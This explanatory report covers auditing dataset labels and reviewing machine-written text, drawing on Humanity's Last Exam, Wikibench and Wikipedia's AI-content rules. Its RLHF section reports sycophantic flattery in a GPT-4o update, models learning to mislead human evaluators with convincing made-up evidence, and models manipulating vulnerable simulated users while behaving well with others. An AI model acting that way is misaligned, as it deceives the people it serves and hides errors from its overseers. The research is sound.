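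In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientific research, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse used both human reviewers and AI, then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. One disputed question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element that chemists expect to be a solid.

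The organisers ran their own check on a similar group of questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every answer that at least one expert disputed. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for settling disagreements between experts, and a team should choose that rule before it sees the results. None of these figures applies to the whole exam, which also covers mathematics, history and other subjects.

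In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. A question passed if it contained enough information to determine one answer, given the field's standard assumptions, and if the official answer was correct, including its units. Outside experts judged each item, several models each attempted it eight times, and the researchers' own experts made the decision. The team kept 668 items (27%) unchanged and revised 1,143 (46%). They couldn't settle the other 689 (28%) and published them separately, noting the kind of expertise each one needed.

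A revision could repair an ambiguous question or a faulty explanation as well as a wrong answer, so the 46% is not the share of wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or answer had been wrong. Zhai and colleagues take this as support for their revisions, but it is weak evidence because models had helped to identify suspect items and propose repairs. Some official answers may therefore have moved closer to those models tend to give. The experts' written reasons are better evidence, since another chemist can check them.

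### Using model judges to decide what people check

Experts are expensive, so a team may ask models to judge every item and send people only the doubtful ones. Scarinci and colleagues did this with 12,726 product descriptions. A program had created each description, along with a statement about the product and a label marking that statement as correct, incorrect or unknown. The majority vote of 21 models contradicted 1,416 of the labels. An expert settled those cases and found that the program had been wrong in about two thirds of them. The researchers accepted the other 11,310 labels without a human check, then audited 400 of them.

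The auditor overturned 12 of the 400, or 3%. All 12 were among the 300 items on which the judges had been split, and none were among the 100 on which they had been unanimous. Because the researchers had deliberately sampled the two groups in different proportions, they weighted the results by each group's share of the accepted labels:

0.592 × 4.0% + 0.408 × 0% = 2.4%.

Accepted labels made up 88.9% of the dataset, so about 2.1% of all its labels are still wrong, provided the expert was right about the disputed ones. Adding these to the errors the expert had found raises the estimated error rate of the original labels from 7.4% to 9.5%.

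Finding no errors in 100 unanimous items is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3% among such items. At that rate, 3.2% of the final labels would be wrong instead of 2.1%. The published margin of error doesn't cover this possibility, because it is calculated as if unanimous labels had no errors.

The auditor could see the judges' answers, so the researchers had a colleague relabel the same 400 items without seeing those answers. The colleague overturned only five, and again none on which the judges had been unanimous. The paper reports that the auditor and the colleague differed on only five items, but if the auditor overturned 12 and the colleague five, they must have differed on at least seven. Both still put the error rate at a few per cent or less. However, both worked on the project, so an outside check would be useful.

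Unanimity may be weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the question is harder. Each product description contained everything a judge needed, but on a difficult chemistry question the judges have to rely on what they learned in training and can all repeat the same mistake. When Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer, it differed from the answer of most human annotators about 9% of the time.

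Judges can also miss most of the errors in one dataset and catch most in another. Guo had two leading models check images that the volunteer had also labelled. In ImageNet-A, they jointly rejected only one of the 14 labels that the volunteer called wrong. In a group of sketches and other unusual pictures, they rejected 65% of such labels. A correction based on the models' record on the second group would have been badly wrong for ImageNet-A.

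In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) divided the work similarly on a task that needs more interpretation. They took claims that scientists made when reviewing other people's papers, such as that an experiment was missing. Two models read the authors' replies and rated how well supported each claim was on a four-part scale, and a person settled their disagreements. When two trained annotators labelled 300 of the claims by hand, their answers matched the earlier labels 90.3% of the time. Most differences were small, and only 1% of the labels were outright reversals.

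We can't attribute the whole gap to difficulty because the studies differ in many other ways. For example, one used 21 judges and the other used two. But a team with hard questions shouldn't assume that its unanimous labels are safe just because unanimous labels were safe for product descriptions.

### Wikipedia's editors label data

*Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is the closest anyone has come to testing the argument from precedent directly. It describes a tool that lets Wikipedia's editors label data much as they write articles. Twelve editors used the tool on English Wikipedia for a week, labelling edits as damaging or not damaging and judging whether the person who made each edit had meant well. Developers could then use the results to test the programs that flag vandalism.

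Each editor recorded a personal label and could mark it as low confidence or add a note. The first label an edit received also became its "primary label", which was meant to show the group's consensus. Anyone could change the primary label, but the software never set it by counting votes. If an editor's own label differed from the primary one, a message suggested discussing the difference. Every edit had its own talk page.

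The editors labelled 757 edits. More than one person labelled 57% of them, so for the other 43% the "consensus" was one editor's opinion. The researchers offered each editor up to $150, which some turned down, and asked for at least ten labels and three discussions a day on five days. Half of the editors contributed more than three times as many labels as required.

To see whether the discussions had improved the labels, Kuo and colleagues used 90 edits that already had labels from Wikilabels, an older system in which one editor judged each edit alone. Wikibench and Wikilabels gave different labels to 33 of them. Five other editors, who knew neither label, then discussed those 33 edits in Wikipedia's usual way. Their conclusions tended to match Wikibench's labels more often than the older ones.

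This is encouraging, but the comparison was between several people talking and one person working alone. A majority vote by the same editors, without discussion, might have done just as well. Nobody rechecked the 57 edits on which the two systems agreed, so any mistake they shared would have gone unnoticed. The standard was another discussion among Wikipedia's editors, which makes sense when the question is what the community considers damaging. It would be a poor standard for a chemistry answer, because two groups of editors could easily share a misconception.

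The discussions uncovered things that votes would have missed. One editor couldn't see what was wrong with adding a photo of a Southeast Asian coffee product, but changed their mind after reading a note from another editor, who lived in Singapore. The note said that the company logo in the picture made it a copyright violation. In another case, editors disagreed about an edit that added more links to an already crowded article. The dispute turned out to be about the word "damaging", which the researchers had barely defined, so the editors wrote a fuller definition. Under that definition, an edit that makes an article neither better nor worse is not damaging.

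They also decided to leave out edits that only administrators could see, and added a warning that the dataset was not a representative sample. One participant worried that, without secrecy, less experienced editors might follow the "big guys".

The new labels changed the result of a comparison between two programs. ORES had learned from labels that editors wrote, while its intended replacement, Revert-Risk, had learned from which edits people later reverted. The developers had judged Revert-Risk better, using reverts as the standard. On Wikibench's labels, ORES ranked a damaging edit above a harmless one 84% of the time, and Revert-Risk did so 79% of the time. In one case, Revert-Risk flagged an edit that removed vandalism, correctly predicting that it would be reverted, but the vandal was the one who reverted it. People revert edits for many reasons, so reverts are not always good labels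 for what people think is right.

### Errors and legitimate disagreement

An audit can overstate the number of errors if the auditors count every difference of opinion as a mistake. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble. The table gives their remedies, and its last column suggests how an auditor might count each source.

| Source | What went wrong | Remedy | In an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
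| Error | The reviewer didn't follow the instructions | Retrain the reviewer, give feedback or remove the reviewer's labels | Count as a wrong label |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't settle the case | Rewrite the instructions or the categories | Hold until the team has decided the rule, then relabel |
| Impossibility | The item doesn't contain enough information | Find more information or drop the item | Count as unsettled |
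| Subjectivity | The answer depends on personal values or beliefs | Rewrite the instructions or the categories | Record the range of answers |
| Identity | The label came from the wrong kind of reviewer, such as a model when the team wanted human preferences | Remove those labels | Replace the label, even if it looks reasonable |

Confusing these sources can harm the annotators as well as the data. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. If the instructions caused the disagreement, the next group of annotators would have disagreed just as much.

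Wikibench's confidence ratings offer one way to tell the sources of disagreement apart. When editors disagree about an edit, it is probably ambiguous if few of them are sure, but they may have different standards if all of them are. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead use a program to work out from each reviewer's past labels which topics, such as weapons or drugs, lead that reviewer to call a text unsafe. This can reveal a mistake, such as a reviewer judging the user's question instead of the model's reply, or a consistent difference in what two groups of reviewers care about.

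Oesterling and colleagues admit that ambiguity and differences in values are hard to separate. For example, a rule against "offensive language" doesn't cover a teacher who quotes an insult in a lesson. The team can add a sentence to cover it, but somebody has to decide whether quoting is acceptable, and reviewers may reasonably disagree. Rewriting the instructions, as Harvey and colleagues recommend for subjective tasks, makes the labels more consistent, but the choice is just as political.

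Munir and colleagues go further, arguing that a single "ground truth" is often an illusion and that majority votes silence minorities. If most reviewers belong to one group, the people being insulted are outvoted, and the majority's sense of what is insulting becomes the official answer. They cite an experiment in which changing the mix of people on a simulated jury changed 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. They would keep the disagreement in the data so that developers can see how different groups judge the same text.

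That argument is strong for questions about offence, safety or taste, but much weaker for labels in general. Munir and colleagues selected 346 papers from nearly 31,000, partly by searching for terms such as "epistemic justice" and "positionality", so their collection leans towards tasks in which people's backgrounds matter. A dataset of unit conversions would raise few of these problems. If three reviewers say that 5 miles is about 8 kilometres and two say 10, the two are wrong, and a model shouldn't learn their answer as a minority perspective.

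Where one answer is right, a team should keep one label. Keeping several would give a model credit for a false answer during testing, or teach it a common mistake during training. A single label also gives critics a definite claim to challenge. FutureHouse showed that an answer in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published research, which it could do only because the exam gave a single answer to the question.

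The label doesn't have to be the majority's choice, and the team should keep the individual votes even after settling on an answer. If the two outvoted reviewers had opened a better source, their votes are the quickest way to find the mistake.

When an item is disputed, it helps to ask each side what evidence would change its mind. If both name the same document or measurement, someone can check it, and the label it contradicts is an error. If they agree on all the facts but still choose different labels, more checking won't help, and the team has to decide whose judgment the dataset should represent.

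## Reviewing machine-written text in large volumes

Experts can audit a few hundred labels, and Wikipedia's editors can argue for a month over one sentence, because people wrote most of the material by hand. A language model can write thousands of articles or answers in a day. Wikipedia has dealt with such text since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so its experience is a fair test of whether open review still works when there is much more text to review. Its editors have responded mostly by keeping machine-written text out, not by checking more of it.

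### From a cleanup project to a ban

In 2023 a few editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and repair AI-written text. They had noticed unnatural writing in articles and reproduced the style with ChatGPT, according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. That gave them catchphrases to look for. The easiest cases to spot still contained part of the chatbot's reply to its user, such as "Up to my last training update".

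*How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* quotes a reviewer who was "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". In August 2025 editors adopted a speedy deletion rule for articles that show clear signs of machine writing. An administrator can delete them without the usual discussion, which can take a week. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument for the rule, which is that if people can "quickly generate a lot of bogus content", editors need to be able to delete it just as quickly.

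In early March 2026 a suspected AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, wrote several articles under the name TomWikiAssist. Ilyas Lebleu, a founder of the cleanup project, told Adair (2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*) that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reported that on 20 March editors accepted, by 44 to 2, Lebleu's proposal to prohibit using language models to write or rewrite article text. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles* gives the count as 40 to 2, apparently from earlier in the discussion.

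Editors may still use a model to copyedit their own writing, or to translate an article if they know the original language well enough to check the result. Under the guideline, they should be cautious even when copyediting, because a model can change a sentence so that the cited source no longer supports it, as The Living Library notes. In September 2026, English Wikipedia began warning people who paste in text that contains a chatbot's hidden markings.

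Nobody knows exactly how much AI text Wikipedia receives. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two detectors on articles created in August 2024 and flagged about 5% of them. They set the detectors to wrongly flag 1% of older articles, so up to a fifth of the flagged articles could be false alarms. But detectors also miss AI text, and the researchers treat their figure as a lower bound. Later estimates for new articles and drafts were about 20% in late 2025 and 15% to 16% in early 2026. The drop may mean the rules are working, or people have become better at disguising AI text. Many drafts never become articles, so readers probably see a smaller share.

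### Detectors and false accusations

A detector is a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. The share of its flags that are wrong depends on both the detector and how common AI text is. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written articles and 1% of human-written ones. If 150 of 1,000 new articles are AI-written, it will flag 135 of those and 8 or 9 human-written ones, so about 6% of its flags will be wrong. Among articles by experienced editors, perhaps only 10 in 1,000 are AI-written. The detector will then flag 9 of those and about 10 human-written ones, so more than half of its flags will be wrong.

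The best detectors now wrongly flag far fewer than 1% of old texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that version 4 of Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. But Pangram caught only 71% of a set of machine-written texts in languages other than English.

Detectors are also easy to evade. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that more than 96% of AI-labelled rewrites of research abstracts escaped Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, after "humanization", which means reworking text to sound less like a model's. The study also found that detectors penalised acceptable AI-assisted editing and put English learners who use AI to translate their work at extra risk. Testing detectors on old web pages can't reveal these false alarms, because the pages' writers didn't have today's editing tools.

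Detectors also have trouble with documents that mix human and machine writing. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) tested Pangram on a 2024 article that openly included passages by ChatGPT, and Pangram rated it 93% human. That total may be close, since a person wrote part of the article, but Pangram confidently classified segments containing some of the ChatGPT passages as human. In other trials, identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed.

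Wikipedia's editors mostly add to articles or rewrite them a piece at a time, which makes machine-written text harder to detect. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on paragraphs, article summaries and neutral rewrites of biased sentences, all written by models in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Detectors trained on labelled examples were right 78% of the time on average, and those without such training were right 58% of the time, little better than chance. People with practice may do better. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), expert annotators were right on 87.6% of about 9,000 examples.

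An editor falsely accused of using AI has no good way to disprove it, and a newcomer may leave. Quartz reports that under the March guideline, reviewers shouldn't act on writing style alone, because some people naturally write like a model. They should also check the editor's record and whether the text follows the site's content rules. Even a very high detector score isn't valid grounds for speedy deletion, 林 (2026) reports in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, a Taiwanese news report on the cleanup project.

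### Real sources that don't support the text

Wiki Education, a non-profit that brings students and academics to Wikipedia, says it is responsible for about 19% of the English site's new active editors. In 2025 it ran all 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022 through the AI-text detector Pangram, which flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month checking those articles. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes what they found.

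Invented sources, an expected problem, appeared in only 7% of the flagged articles. More than two thirds of the articles contained statements that their cited sources did not support, although the sources were real and on the right subject. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault.

Reviewers miss these errors on a quick look because the sentence is fluent, the link works, and the source's title fits the subject, none of which shows that the source supports the claim. When people wrote the text, a real and relevant source was decent evidence that the writer had read it, because most people find a book first and then write down what it says. A model can write a plausible sentence and then supply a plausible source for it. At a September 2026 panel described in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Sage Ross, the organization's technology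 chief, said that models can now produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that linking a particular claim to a particular source is "where AI usually completely breaks down".

Review by other editors doesn't seem to have stopped many of these articles. Patrollers usually check a new article within a day, but a patroller who only confirms that the sources exist would have passed most of these articles. When Wiki Education proposed deleting several of the worst, other editors removed the proposals.

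The check has gaps. Staff examined only the flagged articles, so there is no failure rate for the other 2,900 to compare with, and students who write their own text also misread sources. A claim that fails verification may still be true. Pangram gives Wiki Education its service for free, though there is good evidence that it rarely flags human work. Researchers from two universities, working with Ross, used it to check student edits made from 2015 until ChatGPT's release, and it rated all of them human.

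Models have improved since 2025. In June 2026 Jimmy Wales said that newer models make things up less often but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). 林 gives the example of an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, which cited German and French sources that were real but off topic. The French one was about a different organism.

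Wiki Education avoided arguing about who wrote a flagged text by allowing it back on Wikipedia if an instructor could confirm that the facts were accurate and find them in the cited sources. Some students swore that they had written the flagged text themselves, but many instructors who tried to verify the text couldn't. Checking text against its sources is fairer than relying on a detector's score, because it applies the same standard to honest students and chatbot users and rejects only what the sources don't support.

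### Paid translators using AI

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles into other languages using language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors who checked the translations found sourcing errors. One editor, Lebleu, found that a draft on the La Bourdonnaye family, French nobles, cited a specific book page that didn't mention them. In an article on the 1879 French Senate election, whole paragraphs cited unrelated material. Other translations had swapped sources or added sentences without a source.

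A person can compare a model's translation with the original line by line, which ought to make translation one of the safer uses of a model, but the comparison takes time and a good knowledge of both languages. OKA's job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, which leaves at most two to eight hours for each. Editors said that some translators "clearly have very poor English". OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that there is no fixed quota and that some of the bad cases came from people who produced unusually many articles for the hours they worked.

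Lebleu had checked the first few translations on a list, so the examples weren't hand-picked, but they don't give an error rate for OKA's 1,500 or more articles. The editors didn't ban OKA, but a translator who gets four valid warnings for failed verification within six months is blocked after one more case. Editors may then delete all of that translator's work without checking it, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

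### What Wikipedia's review relied on

Wikipedia's review worked as well as it did partly because human writing came with helpful conditions that nobody had to arrange. Machine-written text weakens or removes most of them.

A believable false article with sources used to take hours to write, and an editor could delete it in seconds. Now a model can write one in under a minute, and checking its sources takes hours. Wiki Education says its staff would spend far more time verifying an AI-written article than researching and writing one themselves. The editors' rules shift some of this work back to the writer. A data team can do the same by requiring the exact supporting passage with every item and rejecting any item that lacks one.

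Clumsy prose used to be a useful warning of weak work. Ross said at the panel that editors had judged how far to trust a newcomer by whether the writing was coherent and showed knowledge of the subject. AI text makes those signs unreliable, and it also helps people who want to promote a company write in a neutral tone, which used to take them some effort.

An account's age and past edits helped Kumar and colleagues' program recognise hoaxes on Wikipedia, and a warning can change how a person behaves. Account histories and warnings may be less useful for machine-written text, because an agent can open a new account and the same model may write for thousands of accounts that seem unconnected. A data team that generates the text itself has an advantage over Wikipedia, because it can record which model and instructions produced each item. However, a model's good record on one subject is weak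 evidence of its reliability on another. For example, a model that is reliable on French grammar may invent page numbers when it cites sources on French history.

Sources used to be mostly independent of the text that cited them, although a student and a few careless journalists could already create a circular citation. LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references and footnotes to French-language news sites that the French publication Next had identified as largely AI-generated. These citations pointed to 2,187 of the about 20,000 sites Next had identified. Two of these sites may agree because the same model wrote both, or because both rephrased Wikipedia. Citing them therefore adds little evidence for a statement, even if the statement is true.

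Wikipedia's readers kept looking at articles, so somebody could notice an error years later. This protection was always weaker than it sounds, since most readers of long-lived hoaxes didn't report them. Visits to Wikipedia fell by 8% in 2025, which the Wikimedia Foundation attributed to AI and social media. A training dataset may have no readers at all, because once a developer has trained on a million items, hardly anyone has a reason to open any particular one.

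Finally, an editor could undo a mistake. Wikipedia stores every version of an article, so restoring an old one takes a click, although copies elsewhere stay wrong, as they did with the coati's name. A language model doesn't store what it learned from each item in a separate place. Each training example slightly changes many of the model's billions of numbers, and later examples change the same numbers again. Deleting an item from the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it. The developer can retrain the model without the item, which is the surest and most expensive method. The developer can also train the model further on corrected examples and test whether the mistake is gone, or go back to a version saved before the bad data came in.

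OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT‑4o in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began the rollback on 28 April, which took about a day, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollback was quick, but it removed the whole update, including changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Restoring a saved version also cannot help if the bad item was in the model's training data from the beginning.

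### Training a model on people's approval

The GPT‑4o update went wrong partly because OpenAI had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people can prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. The new version did well on the company's automatic tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test and trial results and released it.

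Developers commonly train models on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reviewers rate or compare replies, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If reviewers have a bias, the reward model learns it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how training the language model can then strengthen that bias.

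A simplified example shows how much stronger. Suppose a user has stated a false belief, and the model agrees with it in 30% of its replies. Reviewers choose the agreeing reply over a correcting one 62% of the time, only a mild preference. In the standard model of such choices, that corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. If training reaches its optimum and all replies of one kind score the same, then

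new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(gap / β),

where β measures how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. With β at 0.25, the odds are multiplied by about 7.4, and the model now agrees 76% of the time. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps like this were common, and that they shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement.

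Adding reviewers doesn't remove a preference they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could also produce a shared preference. If everyone labels under the same conditions, their judgments may lean the same way, and measuring how often they agree won't reveal it.

A more worrying possibility is that a model learns to make its wrong answers harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run their own tests.

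The researchers compared judgments of each model's answers before and after RLHF. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments for this task and one trained on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site.

| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
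| Story questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Retraining hardly made the answers more correct. The retrained models' arguments for wrong choices were more consistent, and their made-up evidence was more convincing. Their programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, and incorrect programs passed all of the three to five tests a student typically wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the retrained model's programs than on the original's, so their mistakes weren't due to laziness.

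Later work casts doubt on how far this applies to normal training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, an ICLR blog post, examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check an answer. The model being trained saw stories cut so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When the critics trained a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the bad effect disappeared.

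The critics repeated only one of the three set-ups, and they didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. Their result also doesn't show that missing text was the whole cause, because when they kept the newer model and cut the stories short again, it learned very little but didn't get worse. Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that they withheld the story from the reward model because real reviewers don't have time to check long documents.

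The critics are probably right that the numbers in the table exaggerate what a careful developer should expect. But the flawed set-up fairly describes many labelling jobs, where the reviewer gets an answer and an argument but not the source. The critics also accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. One of them, Micah Carroll, had seen the effect of that incentive in an earlier experiment, which trained models on simulated users' feedback (Williams and Carroll, 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

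A team should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy again whenever the model changes. Reviewers who missed 47% of the old model's wrong answers might miss 70% of the new one's, and their approval rate would go up.

### Small languages and feedback into training

In Wikipedia's smallest editions, bad text can return to the site through models trained on it. Volunteers working on four African-language editions told reporters in 2025 that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The reporters also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of pages longer than several sentences contained such translations.

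For a language with few speakers, Wikipedia can be the largest source of text online, so developers use it to train translation systems. A system that learns a wrong verb ending from these pages will reproduce it, and somebody who can't read the language will paste the result into a new article. The next system is then trained on text that contains the mistake in more places. One teenager with a dictionary caused a similar problem on Scots Wikipedia over several years, but machine translation can spread errors faster.

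These figures are estimates, and they don't show how much worse the translation systems have become. The developer may have trouble finding out, because a copied mistake can score as a correct translation if it tests a new system on sentences from the same edition.

A common precaution is to use only text from before ChatGPT, as Quaremba and colleagues did to make sure their human examples were written by people. This works much less well here, because people were already pasting in machine translations before 2022. A fluent speaker has to read the text, and if the language has only a few thousand speakers, fluent readers' time is the scarcest resource in the process.

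### What it would cost to check everything

Suppose a team has one million machine-written items and wants three people to review each item, spending ten minutes apiece. The reviews would take 500,000 hours, or 250 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

A rich company could manage this once. A thousand reviewers would finish in three months, and at $20 an hour their wages would come to $10 million. But ten minutes is short if the reviewer has to find a book and read the relevant chapter. At an hour per item, the job would take 1,500 working years. The company would also have to pay again for the next million items, which a model could produce long before the reviewers had finished the first. Even at ten minutes per item, the job would be too large for volunteers or for a language with few fluent readers.

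### Where to spend reviewers' time

Checking a random sample takes the least work of any way to find out whether the data are fit to use. If two experts each spend an hour per item on 1,000 items, the work takes one working year instead of 250. If they find that 5% are wrong, the error rate for all one million items is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%, before any correction for the experts' own mistakes. But nearly all of the roughly 50,000 wrong items would still be in the dataset, and the team wouldn't know which they were.

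To find errors, the team could divide the million items into 1,000 batches by model, instructions and subject, then have three reviewers each check the same 20 items from every batch. At ten minutes per check, that takes five working years. If a fifth of a batch is wrong, the chance that all 20 sampled items are right is only about 1%. If 2% is wrong, the chance is 67%, so this method can find bad batches but is likely to miss scattered errors. Wikipedia's rule for OKA translators works roughly the same way, with each translator's work as a batch. Rejecting a whole batch also throws away good work, but that matters less when a model can cheaply write a replacement.

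A sample can easily miss rare but serious errors. If a model gives dangerous advice in 100 of the million items, the 20,000 sampled items will include about two of them, with a 13% chance of including none. A reviewer who finds one may take it for an ordinary mistake. The manipulation that Williams and Carroll found would be easy to miss in this way, so the team should deliberately search for the cases where an error would do the most harm.

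Automatic checks are practical to run on every item. A program can confirm that a source exists, that a quotation appears in it, that dates are consistent and that code runs. By Wiki Education's figures, a program that only looked for invented sources would have caught at most 7% of the flagged articles and missed most of those with failed verification. Matching quotations is more useful. When the critics of Wen and colleagues repeated the story experiment, a program marked each quotation as verified only if it matched the story word for word. This stops a model from inventing evidence, but the model can still choose a real sentence that doesn't prove the point, so a person or another model has to read the passage, which is much faster than searching a book.

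Tests for code have a similar limit. The programming problems in Wen and colleagues' experiment had 34 tests on average, but the training used only the two simplest to reward programs. A team should keep some tests out of training so that the model can't learn to pass those tests and nothing else.

Model judges can read every item and pass the doubtful ones to people. OKA now has its translators run each finished draft through a second model that compares it with the original. Zimmermann called the first results "highly effective" but gave 404 Media no figures, and said people still check the translations. A Wikipedia volunteer has built a tool that looks for claims that their sources don't support, and Lebleu says it makes mistakes too, according to 林. Such tools can still be worth having, since the editors in Semnani and colleagues' test found more contradictions with such a tool than without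 it.

The product descriptions that Scarinci and colleagues checked give the best idea of the work saved, since people looked at only about 14% of the labels. For a million items, one expert checking that share at ten minutes each would need 12 working years. About 20,000 labels would still be wrong if the study's estimated final error rate also held there.

Having people review only the items on which judges disagree is riskier when the judges answer from memory, because reviewers won't see a mistake that all the judges share. The team should therefore also give reviewers a random sample of the items on which the judges agreed, along with the source and enough time to read it. It should do this before training, when a bad item can still be removed just by deleting it.
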